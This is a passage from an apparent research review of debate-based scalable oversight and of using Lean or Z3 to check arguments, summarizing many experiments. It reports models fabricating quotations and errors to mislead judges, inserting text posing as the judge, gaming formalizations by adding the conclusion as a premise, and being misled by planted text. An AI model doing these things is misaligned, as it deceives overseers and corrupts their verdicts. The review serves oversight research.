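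Judges did better after debates than after consultancies, but not because they saw more verified text. Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, yet they misled judges more than debaters did. Judges believed consultants who argued for the wrong answer 40% of the time, although every highlighted quotation was genuine. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need fewer quotations than consultants because a claim gains credibility when the opponent cannot refute it.

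*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with models. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the most persuasive. Software tagged a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

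| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Khan and colleagues also tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Model judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Without quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a plot to fit it, and the judge had no way to check it. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the dishonest side more. Limiting debaters to certified material is possible when nearly all the evidence lies in one story. In the pump debate, that limit would have excluded the most important premise, because no software could certify what the law required.

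The tags did not always work, because model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite the instruction not to. Software could delete such quotes before they reached the judge, but strict matching would also delete an honest quotation with one mistyped word.

### What a verified quote leaves open

Suppose the question is whether a captain knew the ship was damaged. One debater argues that the captain didn't know, quoting the line "The hull is sound", and the software confirms that the words are in the text. But the captain read the damage report a page earlier and says this only to calm the passengers. The quotation is real, but the debater's conclusion is false. The opponent can answer by quoting the earlier page.

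This works only if the opponent finds the right passage and the judge pays attention to it. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie. Khan and colleagues likewise found that when people misjudged a debate between models, the usual cause was a weak case for the right answer, mostly because of badly chosen quotes.

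A formal proof has the same limitation, since the debater chooses its premises. It is arguably harder to assess than a quotation, because the judge can read a quotation and form some idea of whether it supports the claim, whereas a judge who doesn't know Lean has to rely on someone else to explain what a Lean theorem means.

### When the judge sees everything

A verified quote gives the judge missing information, but future AI systems will probably also reason better than their overseers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. The study used nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. In three sets, only the debaters could see an article, and a tool verified passages from it. The other six had no hidden article and covered subjects such as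 mathematics, logic, science and image interpretation. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak baseline, because a judge who always hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who half the time hears only the wrong side. They also compared debate with the judge answering alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

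In the next experiment, the models chose which answer to defend. A judge listening to a single consultant was as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. Compared with this, the judge in a debate did slightly worse when the first debater had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. Debate was therefore less likely to reward a model for choosing the wrong answer, even where overall accuracy hardly changed.

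Much of the earlier gain probably came from retrieving evidence. The tasks with nothing hidden included arithmetic and the kind of logic puzzles a solver could handle, but the judge received only prose about them. The experiment therefore left open whether a judge who reasons badly would do better with software to test the reasoning, which is the question that matters for verified debate. The judges were also models from 2023 and 2024 with no training in judging debates.

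### A calculator for the debaters

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of the debaters and consultants but not to the judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without the tool, and DeepSeek-V3 without it. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The questions were 100 word problems from a grade-school mathematics dataset, each with one right and one wrong answer.

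The benchmark measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Its score is twice the gap between the probability the judge assigns to the right answer when an AI argues for it and the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer when an AI argues for that instead. The gap was 0.68 to 0.71 in the different versions of debate and 0.62 when the judge heard no argument. The judge did much worse in consultancy, where it talked with one persuasive AI and the gap was only 0.14 to 0.18.

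Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report scores for each protocol but do not compare debaters with and without the calculator, so its contribution is unknown. There is reason to expect that it was small, because of how the wrong answers were written. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to base them on conceptual mistakes, such as reading "4 more than last time" backwards, and to avoid arithmetic slips, which debaters with calculators would rarely make.

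Suppose someone sold 10 cakes this week, 4 more than last week, and the question is how many they sold last week. One debater says 10 − 4 = 6 and the other says 10 + 4 = 14. A calculator confirms both calculations, but the debaters disagree about which one answers the question, just as the pump debaters disagreed about what "safe" meant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest letting debaters use formal verification on much harder mathematics, where the reasoning itself might be in doubt.

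### One critique that the judge can test

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks in which the judge sees everything, using much stronger models. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A critic, the same model with a different prompt, declared the solution right or wrong and argued for that view. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither debater had an assigned side. For comparison, they also ran consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

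Elasky and colleagues took 976 problems from a collection of programming contests, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The other 120 came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge who approves nearly everything. The F1 score for the label "incorrect" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "incorrect" labels that are right and the share of incorrect solutions that the judge labels "incorrect". Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "correct". If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41.

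| Debater / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: full debate | Judge checked: one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
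| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last three columns show how often the judge checked something itself, such as by tracing an input through the program, when its verdict was right. The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the overall range is about 7 to 16 points.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. The approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more of them. Adding text alone did not have this effect. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairs, adding a second independent consultant made no clear difference to one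 judge and made the other worse.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a gain requires the critic to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. It also requires the judge to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and both failed for the last two, so the five pairs cannot show how much each condition matters. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them does not explain which pairs gained, because this was true of every debater, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

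Debate helped less when the judge was stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was also debating, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better after consultancies. A formal checker would presumably also reduce debate's advantage on problems it covers completely, since a judge who can run the hidden tests doesn't need a debate about whether the program passes them. The researchers chose problems with hidden tests only so that they could score the judges.

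Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing everything after it made no measurable difference to macro-F1 in the three pairs that gained, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues caution that later turns might still be useful in training. Later turns might also matter more in debates in ordinary language. The problem statement fixes what a program should do, so a failing input means the same thing to everyone. In the pump debate, B's counter-model depended on splitting "safe" into two meanings, and A needed another turn to say whether that was fair.

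### Checking that only looks like checking

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a less formal account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one debate that went well and one that did not.

In the first, the problem was to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program treated *s* as impossible only if it was less than *n*. The true minimum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node is a child of the root. The root's subtree then contains *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains one. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and an easy one of its own, then approved the program. The critic pointed out the minimum and gave the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3, where the sum cannot be less than 5. The judge rederived the minimum and rejected the program.

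In the second debate, the program was right for every *n* from 1 upward but wrong for *n* = 0, as the critic pointed out. When *n* = 0, the loop never runs and the program prints 4. The judge made a table of checks, and in the row for zero it described a special case that the program did not contain. It then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence.

Strict instructions don't reliably prevent this. The original prompt instructed the Qwen judges to give a worked check and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Elasky and colleagues examined a sample of debates where the judge overruled both the proposer and the critic, and found that it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Running the program on those inputs would have exposed the mistakes, just as it would have settled the dispute about zero. For judges this weak, software that performs the check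 is probably more useful than an instruction to be careful.

### What a certificate might do to a judge

As the table shows, the two judges that gained nothing checked much less once a critic spoke. The figures have a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, but gpt-oss-20B's drop from 82% to 31% is far larger. The judges seem to have treated the critic's statements as testimony to weigh.

A judge might treat a certificate in the same way. That would be reasonable for the step the certificate covers, since nobody needs to repeat an inference that Lean has checked, but dangerous for the rest of the argument. If a critic's opinion can reduce checking this much, a message that a proof has been accepted might reduce it further, and the judge might never ask whether the premises are true or whether the formal statement matches the English. For example, a judge who saw Z3's `unsat` for the pump argument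 could easily stop checking at that point.

With the logic settled, a careful judge could instead spend all of its effort on the premises. The three stronger judges checked at least as often with a critic as without one, give or take a point, so they might respond to certificates in this better way. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same argument with no certificate, with a certificate for a faithful translation, and with a genuine certificate for a mistranslated step. The main measure would be how often the judges caught the mistranslation.

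The judge in the dispute about zero had a specific input to examine and still got the answer wrong. A counterexample seems safer than a bare message of success because it also gives the judge something specific to examine, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Errors that a checker would remove

In a 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice solved mathematics problems and Bob criticized the solutions. Under pressure to win, the models learned ways of misleading the judge, some of which even a simple checker would catch. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution, which a text search would expose. When they also prompted Bob to mislead, he invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him. A calculator would catch many of those. Letting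 Alice reply to Bob nearly restored the accuracy she had reached with the stronger judge.

With the ordinary judge, Bob often won by pointing to steps that Alice had really skipped. A proof assistant would find such gaps more reliably, because it rejects a proof with a missing step. But finding a gap would not always settle the verdict, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final *answer* was right, and an answer can be right even when a step towards it is missing or wrong. Elasky and colleagues had the same difficulty in pilot debates about olympiad problems, where models often reached the correct answer through nonsensical steps.

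A certificate might help most when an honest critic knows the truth but cannot convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, separately with access to the right answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. A machine-checked refutation would not depend on Bob's ability to persuade, provided the judge accepted it.

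Such a certificate would have to reach the judge separately from the debaters' text, because a debater who can write "the judge is convinced" can also write that Lean has accepted the proof. When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

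### Errors that a checker would leave

Bob also learned to complain about the wording of problems, for instance that a question did not specify whether a number had to be real. This occasionally won him some of the judge's votes. Whoever formalized the problem would have to choose a reading, but the checker could not determine which reading was intended.

The way arguments are presented is a larger problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over which of two suspects was guilty in short detective mysteries, and told both sides to stick to the facts of the story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement: giving too much weight to early information, overlooking fallacies, being impressed by jargon, or preferring longer answers. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

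The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one model judge, so the effect might be smaller without that selection.

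One would expect a formal checker to deal with the fallacies, at least. In fact it would let several of them through. Liu and colleagues used seven, including begging the question, which means assuming what one sets out to prove. That is a perfectly valid argument, and Lean accepts it:

```
example (P : Prop) (h : P) : P := h
```

A false dilemma can be logically valid, so a checker could pass it. If either the butler or the gardener did it, and the gardener did not, then the butler did. The first premise is wrong because it leaves out other suspects, such as the cook. A straw man argument may also validly refute a claim that the opponent never made. A checker would be better at catching a hasty generalization, or the inference that one event caused another because it came first. Neither follows from its premises, so the debater would have to add a premise like "whatever happens before a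 theft causes it", which few judges would accept. But the honest debater would have the same trouble, because fingerprints on a safe don't logically entail who opened it. A checker that rejected every non-deductive step would reject most good detective work.

Other errors have remedies that don't involve logic. People in the same study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Khan and colleagues dealt with a similar bias in model judges by running each judgement twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. This doesn't show that telling people to look for physical evidence would help.

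Prior beliefs are harder to deal with. Carro and colleagues chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. They also put false beliefs in the instructions for model judges. Given these beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

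A checker could help a little here by showing that a US policy limiting the market for supersonic flights implies that there was such a market, so a judge could not consistently accept that the policy existed and deny that the aircraft did. But the checker could not show which of the two beliefs to give up. For that, the judge would need historical evidence and would have to be willing to believe it.

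Using more than one judge may work better against such errors. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 57.6% for people judging alone. Voting did not significantly help the model judges, even in panels of seven. The judges in those panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

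## Experiments on turning ordinary-language arguments into logic

The debate experiments used checks that needed no translation, such as matching a quotation to its source text or running a program. Before Z3 or Lean can check an ordinary argument, someone has to translate it into formulas. Several groups have measured how well language models do this, though none of them ran debates. They gave models arguments, puzzles or textbook theorems, and either compared the results with an answer key or had people or other models judge the translations.

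Errors can enter at three points. A model may write a formula that means something different from the text. It may then revise the formula in response to error messages until the checker accepts something that nobody claimed. Finally, a model may misreport the checker's correct result to the reader. How much these errors matter for a debate depends on how often models make them with the kinds of argument people actually use.

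### Premises that nobody states

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, built NL2FOL, a system that uses a solver to tell fallacies from valid arguments. In one of their examples, somebody meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people like cheese. The system handles it in five steps:

1. A language model separates the claim (a tall man loved cheese) from the conclusion (all tall people like cheese).
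2. It picks out the people and things mentioned, and their properties, such as being tall.
3. It adds background knowledge that links the properties. Here it adds that anyone who loves cheese likes it, and also the reverse.
4. It combines everything into one formula, and a solver looks for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
5. A model puts that case into English. Jane, for instance, is tall, but nothing implies that she likes cheese.

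Lalwani and colleagues combined fallacies from quiz websites and climate news with an equal number of valid inferences. When GPT-4o translated the arguments into logic, the system's F1 score for detecting fallacies was 78% on the quiz examples and 80% on the climate ones. When asked directly, without a solver, GPT-4o scored 96% and 58%. The 96% may be inflated, because the quiz examples are public and GPT-4o could have seen them in training. On the climate examples, GPT-4o alone missed more than half of the fallacies.

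The comparison makes the solver look somewhat better than it is, because the valid inferences came from a separate dataset of short everyday scenes, such as a woman sitting on a park bench. The system therefore never had to recognize a *valid* argument about climate change, which an honest debater would need it to do.

The solver helped once the formulas existed. When GPT-4o judged the same formulas instead, accuracy on the quiz set fell from 78% to 69%. Background knowledge mattered more. Without step 3, which supplied it, accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing. Lalwani and colleagues also attributed 54 of the 100 wrong predictions they examined to missing or wrong background knowledge. One example was the argument that two dogs are fighting in a field, so they are outside. The system classified this as a fallacy because the argument lacked the premise that fields are outside.

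Another example is the argument that a boy does a skateboarding trick because he jumps on a skateboard. The system labeled this valid after adding the premise that whoever jumps on the skateboard does the trick. A debater could reasonably object that the boy might fall off. The added premise serves the same purpose as the bridging premise in the pump debate. It is useful for the judge to see it, because it is the most questionable part of the argument and the word "valid" alone would hide it.

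### A proof that proves very little

In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check models' explanations of fallacies. They gave 107 statements about climate change to 15 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Each model named up to three fallacies in a statement, explained its choice and sketched the explanation in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried up to four times to repair any code that failed to compile.

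One statement was "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now." A model might call this a faulty generalization, because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. In slightly simplified form, the Lean version is:

```
example (Entity : Type) (claim evidence : Entity)
    (Vague Unspecific Broad FaultyGeneralization : Entity → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ c e, Vague e → Unspecific c → Broad c →
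      FaultyGeneralization c)
    (h1 : Vague evidence) (h2 : Unspecific claim) (h3 : Broad claim) :
    FaultyGeneralization claim :=
  rule claim evidence h1 h2 h3
```

Lean accepts this, but the model supplied the rule and all three facts. The names don't affect the check, as with `Safe` in the pump debate, so a proof of `AdHominem` would have passed too. Huang and colleagues state that a pass means only that the conclusion follows from the encoded premises. They did not separately test whether the Lean code matched the explanation.

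For most models, over 90% of the proposed labels came with an explanation that passed. Only about 20% of the labels matched those of human annotators. The 20% figure understates how well the models did. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels for the 107 statements, but the annotators had given most statements only one, so many of its labels could not have matched. Some of the human labels are also strange. For example, the annotators found an "intentional fallacy" in a statement that says nothing more than that a man called Barrie now works at a climate institute in Canberra. Of the 15 models, 14 found no fallacy in it.

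Better labels would raise the 20%, but they would not make the proofs more informative, because almost any explanation can pass if its author is allowed to add a rule that directly implies the conclusion. In a debate, the opponent would have to attack that rule, and the judge would have to settle an ordinary dispute about what counts as a faulty generalization.

### Adding whatever the proof needs

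A translator who wants a proof to succeed can change the premises. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models do this. They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, running each problem three times. Each problem had premises in English and a conclusion to prove or refute.

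In the main setup, the model wrote the premises, the theorem and the proof in one pass, and between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. When the models were free to choose their answer and gave a definite one, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues then ran each problem twice, telling the models to prove "true" in one run and "false" in the other. If the premises are consistent and translated faithfully, a model can prove at most one of these answers. On the 203 problems from FOLIO, a collection of short logic stories, neither model proved both answers for more than 11 problems. Most of the problems where a model proved both had contradictory premises in the original story, such as one that says James works in the lab and also that he doesn't.

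The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 examine the 124 wrong answers from these one-pass runs, and it judged 95 of the translations faithful. It judged a larger share unfaithful with the hint (35%) than without it (16%), though the samples are small.

The result changed when one run translated the problem and a second was given the finished translation and told to prove the theorem without altering the premises. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these it added the conclusion as a premise. This tended to happen after an earlier proof attempt had failed. A program can catch such additions by comparing the premises before and after. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises. Its mistakes were in the translation, where this comparison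 can't find them.

One problem has the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo" and concludes that the country won the most at the last summer Olympics. The argument needs a link between winning in a city and winning at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to prove the conclusion, added the conclusion as a premise, and then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it already mentioned the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. It reported the correct answer, "true", and Claude Opus 4.5 did not detect the substitution.

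Claude Opus 4.5 is an imperfect judge of faithfulness. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found six where it had overlooked an error. In another case, "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adored.

These results are fairly encouraging about models that have no stake in the answer, but a debater has one. Reinforcement learning would reward GPT-5's trick whenever the judge failed to notice it, and would reward DeepSeek-R1's version even more because it is harder to notice. Fixing the premises before anyone writes a proof would prevent GPT-5's trick. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's version requires an opponent who compares each formula with the English.

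### Statements that compile but mean something else

The best evidence on current models comes from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Compilation shows only that a statement is well formed, so they accepted a translation only if it compiled and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness.

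The translation is easy to get wrong in ways that look minor. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum somewhere. In a correct translation, there is a point *x* where the function's value is at least as large as at every point *y*. If the two quantifiers are swapped, the statement becomes that for every *y* there is an *x* where the value is at least as large. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself. Both versions compile and can be proved.

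| Translator | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback and other tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

For the last two rows, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

Three human reviewers examined all 67 of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority found 54 of them unfaithful. One original statement was that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of ten. Since mathematicians disagreed this much about one sentence of algebra, a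 judge without training in Lean probably couldn't settle such disputes by reading the code.

When the model could see Lean's error messages but had no other tools, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. The feedback also produced more misleading output, as the number of statements that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76. Lean's messages steer a model towards code that compiles, and a model can sometimes get its code to compile by changing the theorem.

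GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 seem to have largely solved this problem for textbook mathematics. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of those as real errors. GPT-5.2 had rejected most of the others by mistake, and Lean proved that nine pairs of translations it had graded differently were equivalent. The newer models' true error rates are still unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work.

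Better translation creates a new difficulty for whoever looks for errors. Suppose a share *e* of translations is wrong, the judge rejects a share *f* of the good ones, and it misses a share *m* of the bad ones. The chance that a rejected translation is really wrong is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If an automatic judge of faithfulness wrongly flags 10% of faithful translations and misses 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its flags are correct when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong. In the second case, most of the judge's objections in a debate would be false alarms. A safer rule would require the opponent to show a concrete difference, such as the set containing only the zero matrix, which satisfies the Lean conditions but not the theorem.

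### When the solver settles disagreements

A system can also limit the damage from bad translations by using the solver selectively. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) applied this approach to 960 syllogisms, two-premise arguments built from "all", "no", "some" and "some are not". Half were valid. Some conclusions were believable and others absurd, because models, like people, tend to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions. Five classifiers built from open-weight models voted on each syllogism, and the solver, Z3, decided only when the vote was three to two.

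The votes alone gave 93.4% accuracy, and adding Z3 as a tiebreaker raised it to 94.3%. Z3's result replaced the majority vote 30 times and was correct 19 times, a net gain of eight syllogisms out of 960. The improvement was largest for invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where accuracy rose from 90.2% to 94.5%. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 93.8% on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

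When Z3 was used on every syllogism, it was right only 74.7% of the time. It correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones. This is a surprisingly poor result, since syllogisms are among the simplest arguments. Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute the errors to the language model that extracted each argument's structure for Z3. It misread "no humans that are not made of glass" as "no humans are made of glass", and in another case it treated "birds" and "the class of birds" as two different things. Either error breaks the link between the premises and the conclusion.

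At least one failure seems to have another cause. The premises are that every rose is a flower and that no flower is a tree, and the conclusion is that some trees are not roses. The conclusion follows only if trees exist. Akinfaderin and Diallo assumed that the *subject* of every "all" or "no" premise exists, which guarantees roses and flowers but not trees, so Z3 would have rejected the argument even with a perfect extraction. The same convention may explain other rejections, and debaters could argue about whether to adopt it.

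In all 11 cases where Z3 wrongly overruled the majority, it rejected a valid argument. *LeanSide*, the system that translates students' proofs, erred in the same direction. It marked some correct proofs as wrong and another 4 of the 56 as incomplete, but it rarely passed a faulty proof. This makes sense if the translator isn't biased toward either outcome, because a random slip will usually break a valid argument, which needs all of its parts to fit together, but will seldom repair an invalid one. The errors that Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found under pressure to produce a proof, or at least code that compiles, were more likely to let something faulty through.

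### Training models to use a solver

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to work with Z3 over several turns. The model writes a complete set of formulas, runs Z3, reads the result, makes changes and eventually answers. For training data, the researchers had a teacher model try each problem many times and kept the attempts that reached the right answer using formulas that ran, were not trivial and reflected the content of the question. They trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate these attempts, and then to prefer them to weaker ones.

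The models attempted each of 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks four times. After training, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model had little room to improve, and its accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.5%. In a separate test on five harder benchmarks, the smallest model averaged only 60.3% after training.

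The biggest gains came where the problem already had a logical structure. In ProofWriter, for example, the model gets a list of facts and rules and has to work out what follows. The smallest model answered 7.4% of these problems correctly on all four attempts before training and 92.6% after it. The 37 benchmarks also included medical and trivia questions. Z3 has no facts of its own, so the model has to supply the relevant fact as a premise, and a correct answer mostly reflects the model's factual recall.

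Ganguly and colleagues scored the final answers and measured translation quality indirectly, for example by how much of the question appeared in the formulas. They acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves the meaning. When they trained a model without filtering out formulas that were trivial or unrelated to the question, the share of problems it got right on all four attempts fell only from 40.9% to 40.3%. A model can apparently answer well even when its training does little to encourage faithful formulas, so answer accuracy is weak evidence that the formulas are faithful.

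Their way of interpreting Z3's results would still be useful in a debate. The model checks that the premises are consistent and tests them with the claim negated, but it also tests them with the claim itself. If consistent premises cannot be true together with the claim, they refute it. If they can be true with the claim and can also be true with its negation, they leave the question open, as in the pump debate once B has split "safe" into two predicates. Reporting that the question is open would stop B from presenting the counter-model as evidence that the pump must *not* be licensed.

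VERGE, another system from 2026, sends only suitable claims to a solver. A debate would need to sort claims in a similar way, since most of the pump dispute concerns the law, which a solver has no information about. This sorting matters as much as the solver's work, because a debater would benefit from having a disputed definition treated as a matter of logic.

### Reporting the result

After the solver finishes, someone has to tell the judge what it found. Lalwani and colleagues had a model turn counterexamples into English, but they scored only the verdicts. Huang and Deng (2026) studied this step separately in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, a small logical formula and Z3's verdict on whether anything could make it true. The models only had to report that verdict. The formulas were small enough for the researchers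 to confirm every verdict independently.

The models almost always gave the right conclusion under neutral conditions. When Huang and Deng placed misleading text inside the formula or in a note beside it, the models gave the wrong conclusion 61% of the time, ranging from 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. In more than half of these failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Software that checked only whether the model had quoted the verdict correctly would have missed these cases.

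A warning in the instructions that the formula and notes were untrustworthy reduced the failure rate to 14%. Misleading text written with the warning in mind raised it again, to as much as 43%. Huang and Deng recommend having software, rather than the model, print the conclusion that follows from the verdict. This eliminates the problem for yes-or-no questions when the formula is faithful.

The tested models were small and old by late 2026, and stronger ones may resist better. But a debate judge is in much the same position, because a debater writes a large part of what the judge reads and wants the judge to reach a particular conclusion. If debaters are allowed to annotate their own formulas, they can put misleading remarks in the annotations too. Software could print "the conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3" next to those three premises in plain English, but someone would still have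 to confirm that the plain English matches the formulas.

### Structured steps without a formal language

Some of the benefit of formalization may come from having to list every assumption, which can be done without a solver. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) tested a system based on this idea. One model answers a question with access to web search. Another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each a list of what the argument has established so far. Every step from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation, or something given in the problem.

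Other models then judge the steps separately. They ask whether the justification accounts for *every* change between the two states, not whether the conclusion sounds right. If Δ is the set of changes and *L* is the set of changes that the justification permits, the rule is

Δ(previous state, new state) ⊆ L(justification)

The system allows solving 2*x* + 3 = 7 to get *x* = 2, but it allows dividing both sides of an equation by *y* only if an earlier step has established that *y* isn't zero. An assumption that would go unnoticed in a paragraph has to appear as an added statement with no justification. If any step fails, the system tries to repair the argument, and it doesn't certify the answer unless the repair works.

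The steps are in ordinary language, and several language models check them without a proof assistant or solver. A certificate means only that these models found no errors.

Saldivar and Slivinski ran the system on 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4%. The first model alone answered 83.8% of all 185 questions correctly. The system declined to certify 80 of the first model's answers, though 58 of them were correct. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that all nine mismatches were defensible, but their panel of four models agreed with the answer key on one and rated six as ambiguous.

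The structure did not make the certified answers more reliable than those from a much simpler method. Claude Opus and an OpenAI model each read whole solutions and rated their confidence, and the 105 answers each rated highest were right 92.4% and 93.3% of the time, respectively. But the methods mostly made different mistakes. Theoria and Claude Opus certified 14 wrong answers between them, only two of which both certified. When an answer needed approval from at least two of the three methods, 102 of the 109 certified answers were correct.

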